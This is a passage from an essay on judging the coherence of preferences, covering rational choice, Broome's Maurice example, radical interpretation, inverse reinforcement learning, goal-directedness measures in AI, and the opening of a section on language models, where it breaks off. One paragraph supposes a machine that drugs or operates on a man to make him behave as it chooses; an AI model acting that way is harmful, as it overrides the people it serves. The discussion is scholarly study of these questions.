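Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, leave the options as they are and add the norm as a separate ingredient. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that one may not choose from it. The polite guest's list has one entry, which is that she may not choose y from {x, y}. Let A(S) be the options that the norm permits on menu S, and let C(S) be the options that the person chooses. Her choices are rational relative to the norm if there is a single relation R, read as "at least as good as", such that for every menu S:

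x is in C(S) exactly when x is in A(S) and x R y for every y in A(S)

Any ranking that puts the apple (y) first fits the guest's choices. She takes nothing (x) when the menu is short because the norm permits only that, and she takes the apple when the menu is long because the norm then permits every option. If the list of forbidden pairs is empty, the definition reduces to the ordinary theory of choosing by a ranking.

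Bossert and Suzumura require only that the list leave at least one permitted option on every menu. This makes their method very general, but an observer could abuse it. She could assume that the norm forbids whatever the person did not choose from each menu, and that the person likes all options equally. Any set of choices would then pass the test. The test is informative only if she has evidence, apart from the choices themselves, of which norm the person follows.

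Some of Sen's cases depend on information instead of manners. Someone would accept an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but if he offered her tea or cocaine, she would stay at home. She learns something about her host from the longer menu. Baccelli objects that this reversal depends on the order in which she sees the menus. If she had heard about the cocaine first, and the host had then withdrawn the offer, she would still stay at home, because she would still know what she had learned about him. When we compare the choices she would make with the same information, there is no violation.

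Sen also describes an ascetic who fasts when there is plenty to eat, but eats what little there is when food is short. Baccelli suggests that the ascetic wants the fast to be his own choice, so his preference is really between menus. He prefers a menu with plenty of food to one without, and his choices among menus can satisfy contraction consistency even though his choices among meals violate it.

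Baccelli uses these cases to separate two claims in Sen's article. The first is that every formal condition of consistent choice has reasonable exceptions. The second is that such a condition is binding only given some assumption about the person's preferences. Baccelli doubts the first claim, because in each case the person satisfies the condition under some description of her options (as pieces ranked by size, say, or as whole menus). But he thinks Sen could have put the second claim more strongly. Suppose the polite guest has a twin who makes the same choices and has the same beliefs, but cares nothing for manners. The guest is coherent but the twin is not, even though they differ only in what they care about. An observer therefore needs to know what each of them cares about before she can even list their options properly.

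In *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, Dowding (2002) agrees with Sen that we can't tell whether people are inconsistent without looking at their motives. He denies that this counts against revealed preference theory, in which economists infer preferences from choices. Explaining an action by someone's intentions always involves the context in which she acts, and Dowding thinks that such explanations need the standard account of utility. Sen and Dowding therefore disagree about whether the need to look at motives undermines the economists' theory, and much less about what an observer has to know.

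### Maurice's holidays

So far the observer has only had to find out what people care about. Broome argues that this is not enough.

Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, directs his argument against a moderate follower of Hume, who holds that no preference is irrational by itself but that a person's preferences must be consistent with one another. His example, which Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, sets out in detail, is a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. (Going to Rome instead of climbing strikes him as cultured, not cowardly.) His preferences form a circle:

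home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home

Maurice has an intelligible reason for each preference, and one can defend him by saying that "home" is really two outcomes. Staying at home after turning down Rome involves no cowardice, while staying at home after turning down the mountains does. His ranking is then:

home, having refused Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, having refused the mountains

This ranking is not a circle, so Maurice no longer violates transitivity.

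But anyone can use this defence. The job candidate in Gustafsson's money pump preferred contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. She too can say that A is two outcomes, A when the alternative is B and A when the alternative is C. If she ranks the first above B and the second below C, her preferences no longer form a cycle. This works whatever the three contracts are, and whether or not she has any reason for her preferences. If we allow every such split, no pattern of choices between pairs of options can violate transitivity. A moderate Humean, who criticises preferences only for being inconsistent, would then have nothing left to criticise. Philosophers call this the emptiness problem.

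Broome offers two ways to solve it. The first counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. The second splits outcomes as finely as we like, but requires a rational person to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in a justifier. Broome regards these as essentially the same condition. If it is not rational to care which contract one turned down, the candidate must be indifferent between the two versions of A, which makes her preferences circular again. Maurice avoids inconsistency if cowardice is a good enough reason to prefer one way of staying at home to the other.

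Either solution implies that some preferences are irrational in themselves, such as preferring contract A when the alternative is B to contract A when the alternative is C. A Humean cannot accept this. Broome therefore concludes that a Humean must either become an extreme Humean, who lets people have any pattern of practical preferences, or stop being a Humean.

Money pumps do not settle the dispute. Suppose Maurice has booked a climbing trip. He pays a little to swap it for a trip to Rome, and a little more to swap Rome for staying at home. A trader then offers him the climbing trip again. He pays to go climbing because it would now be cowardly to stay at home, and he ends up where he started with less money. Treating "home" as two different options has not protected him. Broome replies that this is sharp practice. By offering the mountains again, the trader took away the kind of evening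 at home that Maurice had paid for, as if he had stolen Maurice's shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader knew nothing that Maurice didn't, and that if avoiding money pumps has any practical point, it must be to avoid trades like these.

Broome seems right that losing money this way does not prove Maurice irrational. The man in Carlsmith's example also lost money when he swapped his opera ticket back after the star fell ill, and that did not prove him irrational either. But Broome's defence of Maurice makes money pumps less useful as an argument for transitivity, because the candidate can make the same complaint about the dean. To answer her, the dean must already have established that contract A is the same outcome whatever she turned down to get it.

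### Three rules for telling outcomes apart

An observer who wants to test Maurice and the candidate needs a rule for deciding when two outcomes are different. She might count any difference that anyone can describe, any difference that the agent cares about, or only differences that justify a preference. The table shows how these rules apply to Maurice and to two versions of the candidate, one who does not care which contract she turned down and one who cares about this for its own sake and can give no further reason.

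| Outcomes differ if | Maurice | Candidate who doesn't care what she turned down | Candidate who does care | What the observer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can describe a difference | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent | No knowledge of the agent and no view about value |
| The agent cares about the difference | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent | Knowledge of what the agent cares about |
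| The difference justifies a preference | Consistent if cowardice is a justifier | Inconsistent | Inconsistent, if what she turned down is no justifier | A view about what is worth caring about |

If every describable difference makes two options distinct, the observer needs no theory of value, but she will never find that anyone's preferences are circular. Baccelli and Mongin quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who warned in 1975 that if nothing constrains how we interpret outcomes, we can always describe people's choices so that they satisfy the axioms. A theory built on those axioms would then neither predict what people do nor guide them.

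### Whether the agent's own concerns are enough

Humeans have mostly replied to Broome by defending the rule based on what the agent cares about. James Dreier pointed out in 1996 that an observer may be able to excuse a set of preferences by attributing some unusual concern to the agent, but that doesn't show the agent has that concern. If the candidate doesn't care which contract she turned down, her preferences are circular, even though somebody else might have cared.

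Dreier also explains how transitivity can still rule out some preferences after we have split the outcomes. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and staying at home having refused only Rome, because if mountaineering were available, he would be refusing that by staying at home. But he can imagine staying at home without any cowardice and ask himself whether he would like that better than mountaineering. He prefers staying at home in this way to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to prefer it to mountaineering too. If he would still rather go mountaineering, then cowardice did not make the difference, and his preferences are circular even with "home" split in two. Dreier calls a preference between options that can't be offered together non-practical, because nobody could act on it. An observer could not learn it by watching Maurice choose and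 would have to ask him.

Filipović objects that this test is too easy to pass. His example is Herb, an investor whose only objective is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen. But he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. Herb can report all the non-practical preferences Dreier asks for, and his practical preferences will still look circular.

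Herb is a less troubling case than he seems. If he wants only a high return, he does not care for its own sake which shares he turned down, and that does not affect the return on Fiat either. By his own standards, he then has no reason to treat Fiat as two different options depending on what he turned down. If he does care which shares he turned down, a high return is not his only objective. In another version of the example, Herb expects Italian shares to do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. His fault there, as Hume would have said, is a foolish belief about the stock market.

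Filipović's stronger objection is that people classify outcomes and rank them by the same interests. If someone ranks an outcome high in one pairing and low in another, something about the pairings probably moved her, and she can nearly always cite it as a reason for counting the outcome as two different ones. The rule would then excuse almost everyone who has circular preferences and briefly reflects on them.

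How serious this is depends on whether an observer can check what people say about themselves. Philip Pettit's version of the rule counts outcomes as different if they differ in properties that the agent wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this is a separate rule, since these properties are just the agent's reasons for her preferences. But a property such as cowardice can occur in many situations, so the observer can look for other signs that Maurice minds being a coward. If he does, he will presumably mind it at the dentist's as well. The candidate who minds only having turned down C for A has a concern that may never show up outside the circle it is used to excuse. She may be telling the truth, and if so, a consistent Humean should call her coherent but odd. The observer can still reasonably be more doubtful of her than of Maurice, based on evidence about her psychology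 rather than a view about what is worth wanting.

Checking can also show that a proposed concern does not explain what people choose. Baccelli and Mongin examine a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, which involves two choices with prizes in millions of francs. In each, someone draws one of 100 numbered balls.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | 100 | 100 | 100 |
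| First choice, riskier option | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safer option | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier option | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. This violates the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence. The principle implies that the last 89 balls should not affect either choice, because they pay the same under both options. A common defence is that someone who draws ball 11 after giving up a certain 100 million will feel regret, so "nothing, with regret" is a different outcome from plain nothing.

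Baccelli and Mongin point out that if we count regret, we have to count it everywhere. Someone who took the safer option and drew one of the first ten balls would also feel regret, because she could have had 500 million. If she compares what she got on each ball with what the other option would have paid on the same ball, the possible regrets are identical in the two choices and give her no reason to switch. Disappointment works better, because it depends on comparing what she got with what her own gamble might have paid. The riskier option pays 139 million on average in the first choice but only 50 million in the second, so getting nothing is more disappointing in the first. Someone who avoids disappointment can make the choices Allais recommended. But on Baccelli and Mongin's analysis she then violates the sure-thing principle, which the redescription was meant to save.

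Another Humean reply is that Broome has blamed the wrong theory. Mamou, whose argument Filipović also discusses, holds that decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything relevant to the agent, and that some other theory must determine which description is correct. Maurice is therefore inconsistent under the description with three holidays but not under the one with four outcomes. This reply may answer the objection that decision theory is empty, but it does not help an observer, who has to choose a description before she can judge Maurice. According to Filipović, Pettit took the same dependence on description to show that decision theory is not autonomous.

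### Refusing to split outcomes

An observer could avoid these difficulties by describing options coarsely. Filipović proposes that we describe options as things a person can choose or exchange regardless of the alternatives. Staying at home is then the same option for Maurice, whichever alternative he turned down. Some other facts about history still count, so $100 that a person stole can differ from $100 that she was given.

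On this description, Maurice's preferences are circular and the polite guest violates contraction consistency. Filipović accepts that such people can be rational and gives up the idea that transitivity binds everyone in every situation. If Maurice finds all three holidays acceptable, he can take the first one that comes up, and nobody will get him to keep swapping one for another. Filipović also cites Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, who reviewed more than a hundred studies and found no evidence that anyone had turned people who violate the axioms into money pumps.

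An observer who keeps both transitivity and the coarse descriptions is in a worse position. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that when economists treat outcomes as mere bundles of goods, they allow you to prefer an apple to a banana but not to care about what is left for anyone else. The observer would have to call both the polite guest and the spiteful one incoherent, because each cares about something her list of options leaves out. She would be neutral between kindness and spite, but she would still be ruling that neither can matter to a coherent person choosing from the fruit basket.

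### What a requirement of indifference presupposes

Broome's rule lets Maurice keep his concern about cowardice and can deny the candidate hers, but the different treatment needs an explanation. In Broome's theory, a difference is a justifier if it affects how good the outcome is. Filipović tests this with a variation on the Maurice example, developed from a point by José Luis Bermúdez. This Maurice is not worried about cowardice, but he knows that if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing that after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly makes the evening worse and so counts as a justifier, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen does not. If feeling silly does not count, Maurice may ask why he should ignore something that matters to him. Broome would need a list of feelings that it is rational to act on.

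Baccelli and Mongin notice that Broome's rule is ambiguous. When we ask whether a difference makes a preference "rational", we may be taking the person's desires as given. The polite guest's preference then counts as rational, since she wants to be polite, but Broome's rule hardly differs from the rule based on what the agent cares about. We may instead be asking whether her desires are justified. We would then have to decide whether politeness was appropriate at that table, and perhaps what justifies politeness as a social institution. Broome can criticise someone who sincerely cares about the wrong differences only on this more demanding reading.

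The demanding reading brings in a view about what is worth preferring, but that view can be much weaker than a moral theory. A requirement of indifference forbids people to care about certain differences, but it does not rank outcomes that differ in other ways. Suppose an observer's only view about value is that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, which of two job contracts one turned down. She can judge the candidate inconsistent, but she will still pass an agent that prefers harming everyone to helping everyone, as long as its preferences are otherwise in order. Her requirement still fails the relabelling test, because it forbids a preference between two particular outcomes and would allow the same preference between others.

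Maurice's case requires more of the observer. Suppose one observer thinks that cowardice makes a life worse, and another thinks that a man who is afraid of heights has no reason to be ashamed of staying at home. Under Broome's rule, the first would call Maurice consistent and the second would call him inconsistent, although they agree about everything he feels and does and disagree only about a virtue. Filipović adds that what counts as cowardly varies with context, so two people with the same preferences and reasoning could get different verdicts in different places. An observer who goes by what Maurice cares about avoids this result, but she has to accept the candidate's strange concern if it is sincere.

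In *Natural Reasons* (1989), Susan Hurley argued that an observer can attribute preferences to someone only if there are substantive limits on what a person could intelligibly want. Without such limits, the observer could always explain an apparent inconsistency by inventing a stranger desire.

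## Reading beliefs and desires off behaviour

Hurley's observer has a more general problem, because coherence is a property of attitudes and she can see only behaviour. Suppose she watches a woman stir arsenic into her uncle's tea. The woman may want him dead and know what arsenic does, or she may want him well and think arsenic is a tonic. Either explanation fits the action, because what people do depends on their beliefs and desires together.

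Watching the woman for longer helps the observer find out what she believes only if the observer starts with some idea of what she wants. Suppose she falls ill and does not take the powder herself. This suggests that she doesn't believe it is a tonic, but only if she wants to get better.

### Charity about beliefs and desires

Donald Davidson and David Lewis thought that interpreters fill this gap with a principle of charity, the rule of assigning beliefs and desires that make the agent largely reasonable. In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, but nothing yet about what he believes, wants or means. Lewis asks how the physical facts about Karl determine these things, not how anyone could find them out in practice.

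He lists six principles that a correct interpretation must more or less satisfy. Four of them concern Karl's language. The other two are:

- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Of all the things he could do at a given time, the one he does should have the highest expected utility by his own lights.
- Charity: Karl should believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire.

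The interpreter has to go by her own opinion of what Karl ought to desire. Lewis asks whether it would be better to go by an opinion she doesn't hold. Davidson had already sought, in 1970, a theory that makes a person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", again as judged by the interpreter's own standards.

The arsenic example shows why charity about beliefs alone would not be enough. An interpreter who assumed only that Karl's beliefs were mostly true could explain anything he did by attributing to him whatever desire fit. Lewis suggests that, rather than the interpreter simply attributing her own desires to Karl, there should be some set of basic values that would lead to roughly her desires given her beliefs, and to roughly Karl's desires given his. The match is only rough because upbringing also affects what people value, such as whether Karl has learned to like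 raw eel.

The rationalization principle makes coherence partly an assumption. If the interpreter chose Karl's attitudes because they made his choices maximise expected utility, she cannot claim to have discovered that his choices do so. She can still find lapses, since Lewis requires only an approximate fit and allows for people like the compulsive thief, whose desires are confused. But if no reasonable set of attitudes fitted Karl's behaviour, she would have to conclude that he had no beliefs or desires, and so nothing that could be incoherent.

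Rationalization also leaves much open about what a person believes and wants. Davidson and Lewis both relied on Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which derives a person's probabilities and utilities from their preferences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, point out that Jeffrey's theory fixes only the product of the two. A probability of 0.6 and a utility of 2 have the same product as a probability of 0.4 and a utility of 3. Suppose Karla likes the thought of having a successful career while it snows in London, and also of having one while it snows in Copenhagen. An interpreter who knew every choice she was disposed to make might still not know which of these she thought more likely. The problem disappears if, for everything Karla might want, there is something she wants more, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people are like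 this.

They also do not expect charity to settle the matter, because three interpreters with different desires would charitably read Karla in three different ways. Davidson accepted some indeterminacy, which he compared to the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. Lewis held that if two conflicting interpretations ever satisfied every known principle perfectly, there must be an undiscovered principle.

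### Wanting a saucer of mud

Charity about desires would be easier to defend if some desires made no sense at all. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud and, when asked what for, replies that he just wants it. Anscombe thought that anyone who took him seriously would try to find out what he saw in the mud. He might see it as a symbol, find it delightful, or want something to call his own. She concluded that to want something is to see it as good in some way.

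The man could still satisfy all four axioms, since they don't depend on what is preferred. If he crosses town to buy mud, gives up his lunch to pay for it, and is upset when it dries out, an observer also has good evidence that he wants it, even if she can't see the appeal. Anscombe might reply that he has a compulsion rather than a want, but the observer could still predict what he will do and check whether his plans fit together.

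But she relies on him being ordinary in other ways. She assumes he knows where the shop is, would rather not be hungry, and hands over money because he wants what it buys. If he walks past the shop one morning, she can guess that he is late for work. If all his wants were as strange as this one, she could not tell whether he had failed to notice the shop, lost interest in mud, or wanted to walk past exactly one shop that day.

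### Whether the observer must share the agent's values

These considerations suggest an argument that nobody can judge coherence without a theory of value. To judge whether an agent's attitudes fit together, an observer must first know what those attitudes are. Many combinations of beliefs and desires would explain the same behaviour, and she can choose among them only by assuming that the agent mostly wants what is worth wanting. She therefore needs a view about what is worth wanting. If the argument works, it also implies that no agent she can interpret is wholly bad.

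The weak step is the inference that wants the observer can understand are good. Anscombe did not make this inference. She discussed Satan's line in *Paradise Lost*, "Evil be thou my good", and allowed that he could call this good because his will would remain free and unsubmissive. Most poisoners' motives are easier to understand than Satan's. The observer knows what it is like to want money or to be tired of a relative, and can use this to interpret the woman with the arsenic without thinking that either is a reason to kill anyone.

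Charity as Lewis describes it favours the interpreter's values, whether or not they are good. A poisoner who followed his rule would expect other people to share her basic values, and might interpret them very successfully if they did. The rule requires their values to be similar to hers, but not to be good.

The arsenic example also shows that an observer can sometimes judge coherence before settling on an interpretation. If the woman wants her uncle dead and knows that arsenic kills, her action fits her attitudes. It also fits them if she wants him well and thinks arsenic will cure him. The observer can therefore judge the action coherent without knowing whether the woman meant to kill her uncle. Coherence is harder to judge when an agent looks competent on one reading and hopeless on another.

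### The chess player who loses

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that one can never tell from behaviour alone which of these readings is right. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer is used to infer what a person wants from what the person does. Most such methods assume that people choose the best option, perhaps with random errors. Real people make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann asked what could be inferred about someone whose degree of rationality was unknown.

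They describe an agent with three things. A policy, π, specifies what the agent does in every possible situation. A reward function, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation and represents what the agent wants. A planner, p, takes a reward function and produces a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. The observer knows the whole policy and looks for a planner and a reward function that fit it:

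p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R.

Suppose a chess player can checkmate his opponent but instead gives away his queen and loses. Let R be a reward function that favours winning, and −R its negative, which favours losing. The table lists some explanations that fit what he did.

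| Explanation | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| He wants to win but overlooked the mate | Chooses well, with human blind spots | R |
| He wants to lose and is good at it | Chooses the best move | −R |
| He wants to win but always does the worst thing for it | Chooses the worst move | R |
| He wants nothing and moves out of habit | Makes the same moves whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
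| He wants to make exactly the moves he makes | Chooses the best move | 1 for each move he makes, 0 for all others |
| He wants to avoid exactly the moves he makes | Chooses the worst move | −1 for each move he makes, 0 for all others |

The second and third explanations are a special case of a general result. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p with −R produces the same policy as p with R, because the two minus signs cancel. A perfect maximiser of −R therefore behaves exactly like a perfect anti-maximiser of R.

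Watching more games would not settle what the man wants, because the policy already includes all his games. Suppose he beats everyone except his young daughter. He seems to be letting her win, but a planner can vary with the situation, and one that chooses well against strangers and terribly against daughters also fits everything he does. With that planner, he may want to beat her.

Someone who made this mistake while trying to help him could serve him badly. Armstrong and Mindermann define regret as how much less value the chosen policy achieves than the best policy would. They apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the greatest regret possible. Since behaviour rules out no reward function, the helper can't exclude that one.

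### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Most of these explanations seem silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer can't reliably exclude them by preferring the simplest. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, and the silly explanations are very simple by this measure.

If a planner and a reward function fit a policy, applying the planner to the reward function produces that policy. A program for the pair therefore needs only a little more code to produce the policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The last three explanations in the table are among the simplest available, because producing them takes only the policy and a few extra instructions, such as "give 1 to the move the policy makes and 0 to the others". Reversing the signs of both planner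 and reward also takes very little code, so "wants to lose and is good at it" is about as simple as "wants to win and always does the worst thing for it".

These results hold only for programming languages in which the extra instructions are short. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation was a single character and all the others were enormously long, but they would have to know the true explanation first. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, counting running time as well as length does not help much, and neither does requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex.

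Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most of us would accept is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they do about the Allais choices. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part as a conjecture, and it is less secure than the rest. Even if it were wrong, simplicity would still not distinguish a reasonable explanation from its double negative.

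### What "normative assumptions" assume

People nevertheless interpret one another all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that interpreters must share "normative assumptions", which concern the planner or the reward function and cannot be deduced from observation. The name suggests that interpreters need ethics, and the chess player is a good test of whether they do.

Suppose the observer assumes that the player usually chooses what is better by his own standards. This rules out explanations in which he always does what is worst by those standards. The assumption passes the relabelling test because it applies equally whether he wants to win or to lose. If she also assumes that he cares about how the game ends and not about the moves themselves, she can rule out the explanation that he wants to make exactly the moves he makes. This second assumption restricts what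 he can want but is still neutral between winning and losing.

She is left with two explanations: the man wants to win and missed the checkmate, or he wants to lose and saw it. To choose between them, she might assume that people who sit down to play chess usually want to win. This assumption treats winning and losing differently, but it is about what people want, not what is worth wanting, so even someone who thought chess was a waste of a life could make it.

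Armstrong and Mindermann call their theorem an instance of Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is", with the person's reward function as the "ought". Treating the reward function this way makes sense for a machine that has to serve the chess player, because what he wants determines what the machine should do. For someone who only wants to understand him, what he wants is a psychological fact like any other, though she cannot establish it from his behaviour alone.

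Armstrong and Mindermann describe another case in which a moral assumption could enter. Suppose a machine drugs a man, or operates on his brain, so that he behaves as the machine has chosen. One explanation is that he is still rational and now wants something new, and another is that he wants what he always wanted but the machine has overridden his ability to pursue it. An observer might choose the second because she thinks people have a right to their own minds. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their mathematics does not capture ideas such as self-determination, and by their definition a machine overrides a man's wishes even if it merely fails to make him perfectly rational.

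### Utility functions that fit anything

The player who wants to make exactly the moves he makes is perfectly rational, and an observer could say the same of anything that behaves in any way at all. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives the general construction. Let h be the whole history of the world up to some moment and a an action. Define a utility function as follows:

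U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after h, and 0 otherwise

This utility function gives the agent 1 at every step, and anything that behaved differently would get less. A robot that only twitches therefore maximises utility. So does Gustafsson's job candidate, who pays $60 to end up with the contract she started with, if each of her trades earns her a point. This is the extreme case of redescribing options, since every history counts as a different outcome.

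The axioms still have content. Most of them are about lotteries, but Shah's observer sees only an agent picking one history over others. If she could offer the agent gambles and see what it would do in each case, she could catch it violating the independence axiom. But she would first have to stop the agent from counting each gamble as a new kind of outcome.

Shah was arguing against the claim that very intelligent machines will be coherent and will therefore pursue goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The twitching robot does not do this. Grace nevertheless disagrees with Shah, and thinks that coherence arguments give some reason to expect goal-directed behaviour. Other critics point out that developers train machines by scoring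 results, which would tend to eliminate a machine that liked going in circles. That may well be true, but it is a fact about training, and Shah claimed that coherence alone does not imply a goal.

Another reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that the argument is sound and proposes using description length to identify goal-directed behaviour. Roughly, a system has a goal if mentioning the goal shortens the description of what it does. By this test the robot has no goal, since "it twitches" is already short. The test does not help the observer tell whether the chess player is skilfully losing or perversely failing to win, because those descriptions are about the same length.

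### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

An observer can choose a utility function and ask how much it helps her predict an agent's behaviour, rather than whether some utility function fits that behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does.

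The observer begins with a candidate utility function U. For each average utility that the system could achieve, she finds the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. These policies represent pursuit of U at every level of competence. She then picks the one that best predicts what the system does and compares it with guessing at random:

MEG(π, U) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

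Here π is the system's actual policy, m is one of the observer's predicting policies, d is the option the system chooses in situation s, and n is the number of options it has. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse's behaviour also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so the average log probability it gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between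 two options, and a mouse that chose at random would score 0.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. Under this measure, minimising U is as good evidence of being directed at U as maximising it, so the measure cannot distinguish the maximiser from the anti-maximiser, and neither could Armstrong and Mindermann's observer. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance. An observer who did this would be assuming that agents tend to get what they want, which is again an assumption about skill.

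If the observer has no particular goal in mind, she can try a whole class of utility functions and take the highest score. If those functions may be about the system's own actions, every system that never acts randomly gets the maximum score, for the reason Shah gave. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by restricting the functions to other variables, such as where the cheese ends up. The observer does not need to think that cheese is good for mice, and she could use the same procedure to look for a goal of curing people or of poisoning them.

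The goal that scores highest may not be the agent's actual goal. In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed a small grid, past a cliff, to reach a row of rewarded squares. As the researchers made the task easier by lengthening the row, the agent's score for its actual reward function fell, because doing well was weaker evidence that it was trying. Its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest rewarded squares and so looked as if it wanted only those.

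The measure can also make a means look like an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a target only through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. If the poisoner can inherit only through her uncle's death, she will score at least as high for his death as for his money, even if she wants only the money and is sorry that he dies.

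A low score is weak evidence that a system has no goals, since the observer may have left out the variable the system cares about. The score also depends on the situations the system happens to meet, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice leads them into different situations. To calculate the score, the observer must be able to try out other policies in the same environment, which may take too much computing power if the environment is complicated.

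### Looking inside

Some of these difficulties arise because the observer sees only what the agent does. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which it would help to see how the agent decides. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds both of the remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens, and be calling so that he can enjoy a big win.

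Suppose Alice is a program and the observer can read her code. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both versions make the same move in this hand, but for opposite reasons, and the observer can tell from the code which reason she had. But the observer has to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and the parts of a human brain have no labels.

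Even in a simple animal, it can be hard to establish what an internal state represents. Steve Petersen's *Machines learning values* (2020) discusses a frog that snaps at a small dark metal ball flying past. We could say that the frog mistook the ball for a fly, or that it was after small dark moving things and made no mistake. We might not be able to choose between these descriptions even with a complete map of the frog's nerves. Petersen, following Dennett, thinks that fewer descriptions remain plausible as a creature becomes more sophisticated. A frog that could also smell and hear its prey, and that moved to another pond after catching too many metal balls, would more plausibly be after flies.

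The same uncertainty affects goals. A machine that gets a reward when its camera shows a pile of paperclips may want paperclips or only pictures of them. Petersen suggests that if the reward also depends on the feel of wire and the sound of clips landing on the pile, it is more plausible to say that the machine wants paperclips.

MacDermott and colleagues thought that studying the inner workings of neural networks might reveal which variables a system cares about and give answers that remain correct in new situations. In 2024 they considered this research too undeveloped to replace the study of behaviour. They planned to combine the two by applying their measure to utility functions defined on a network's internal states.

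Evidence about an agent's internal workings still needs interpretation. Lewis's interpreter knows everything about Karl's brain but still needs the principles to work out what Karl believes and wants. Suppose an observer opens up a chess program and finds that it gives each move a number, with higher numbers for moves that lead to winning, and plays the move with the lowest number. She could say that the program wants to lose and that the numbers measure how poorly each move serves that goal. She could also say that it wants to win and always picks the move it rates worst. Both descriptions fit, even though she has seen every step of the calculation.

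Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, offers a way to choose. He came to think that an interpreter should find the scheme that works best for a whole kind of creature, then apply it even to unusual members of that kind. For example, if a hardware state means that a particular number is in memory in other calculators of the same model, it means the same in a defective one, even if it no longer has the usual effects. If thousands of copies of the chess program play the move with the highest number, and this copy plays the lowest because of a fault, then by Lewis's rule it wants to win and is broken. If the manufacturer had built every copy to play the lowest, the rule would imply that this one wants to lose and is good at it. Lewis accepts that there may be no fact about which interpretation is right if the program is the only one of its kind, or if the observer can't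 tell which kind it belongs to.

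## Measuring the coherence of language models

Language models are in some ways easier to study than frogs or chess players. A researcher can ask a model thousands of questions about what it prefers, start a new conversation each time so that no answer affects the next, and repeat a question to see whether the answer changes. Researchers say a model prefers one outcome to another if it picks the first more often. This need not mean that it wants or feels anything.

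### A utility function for 500 outcomes

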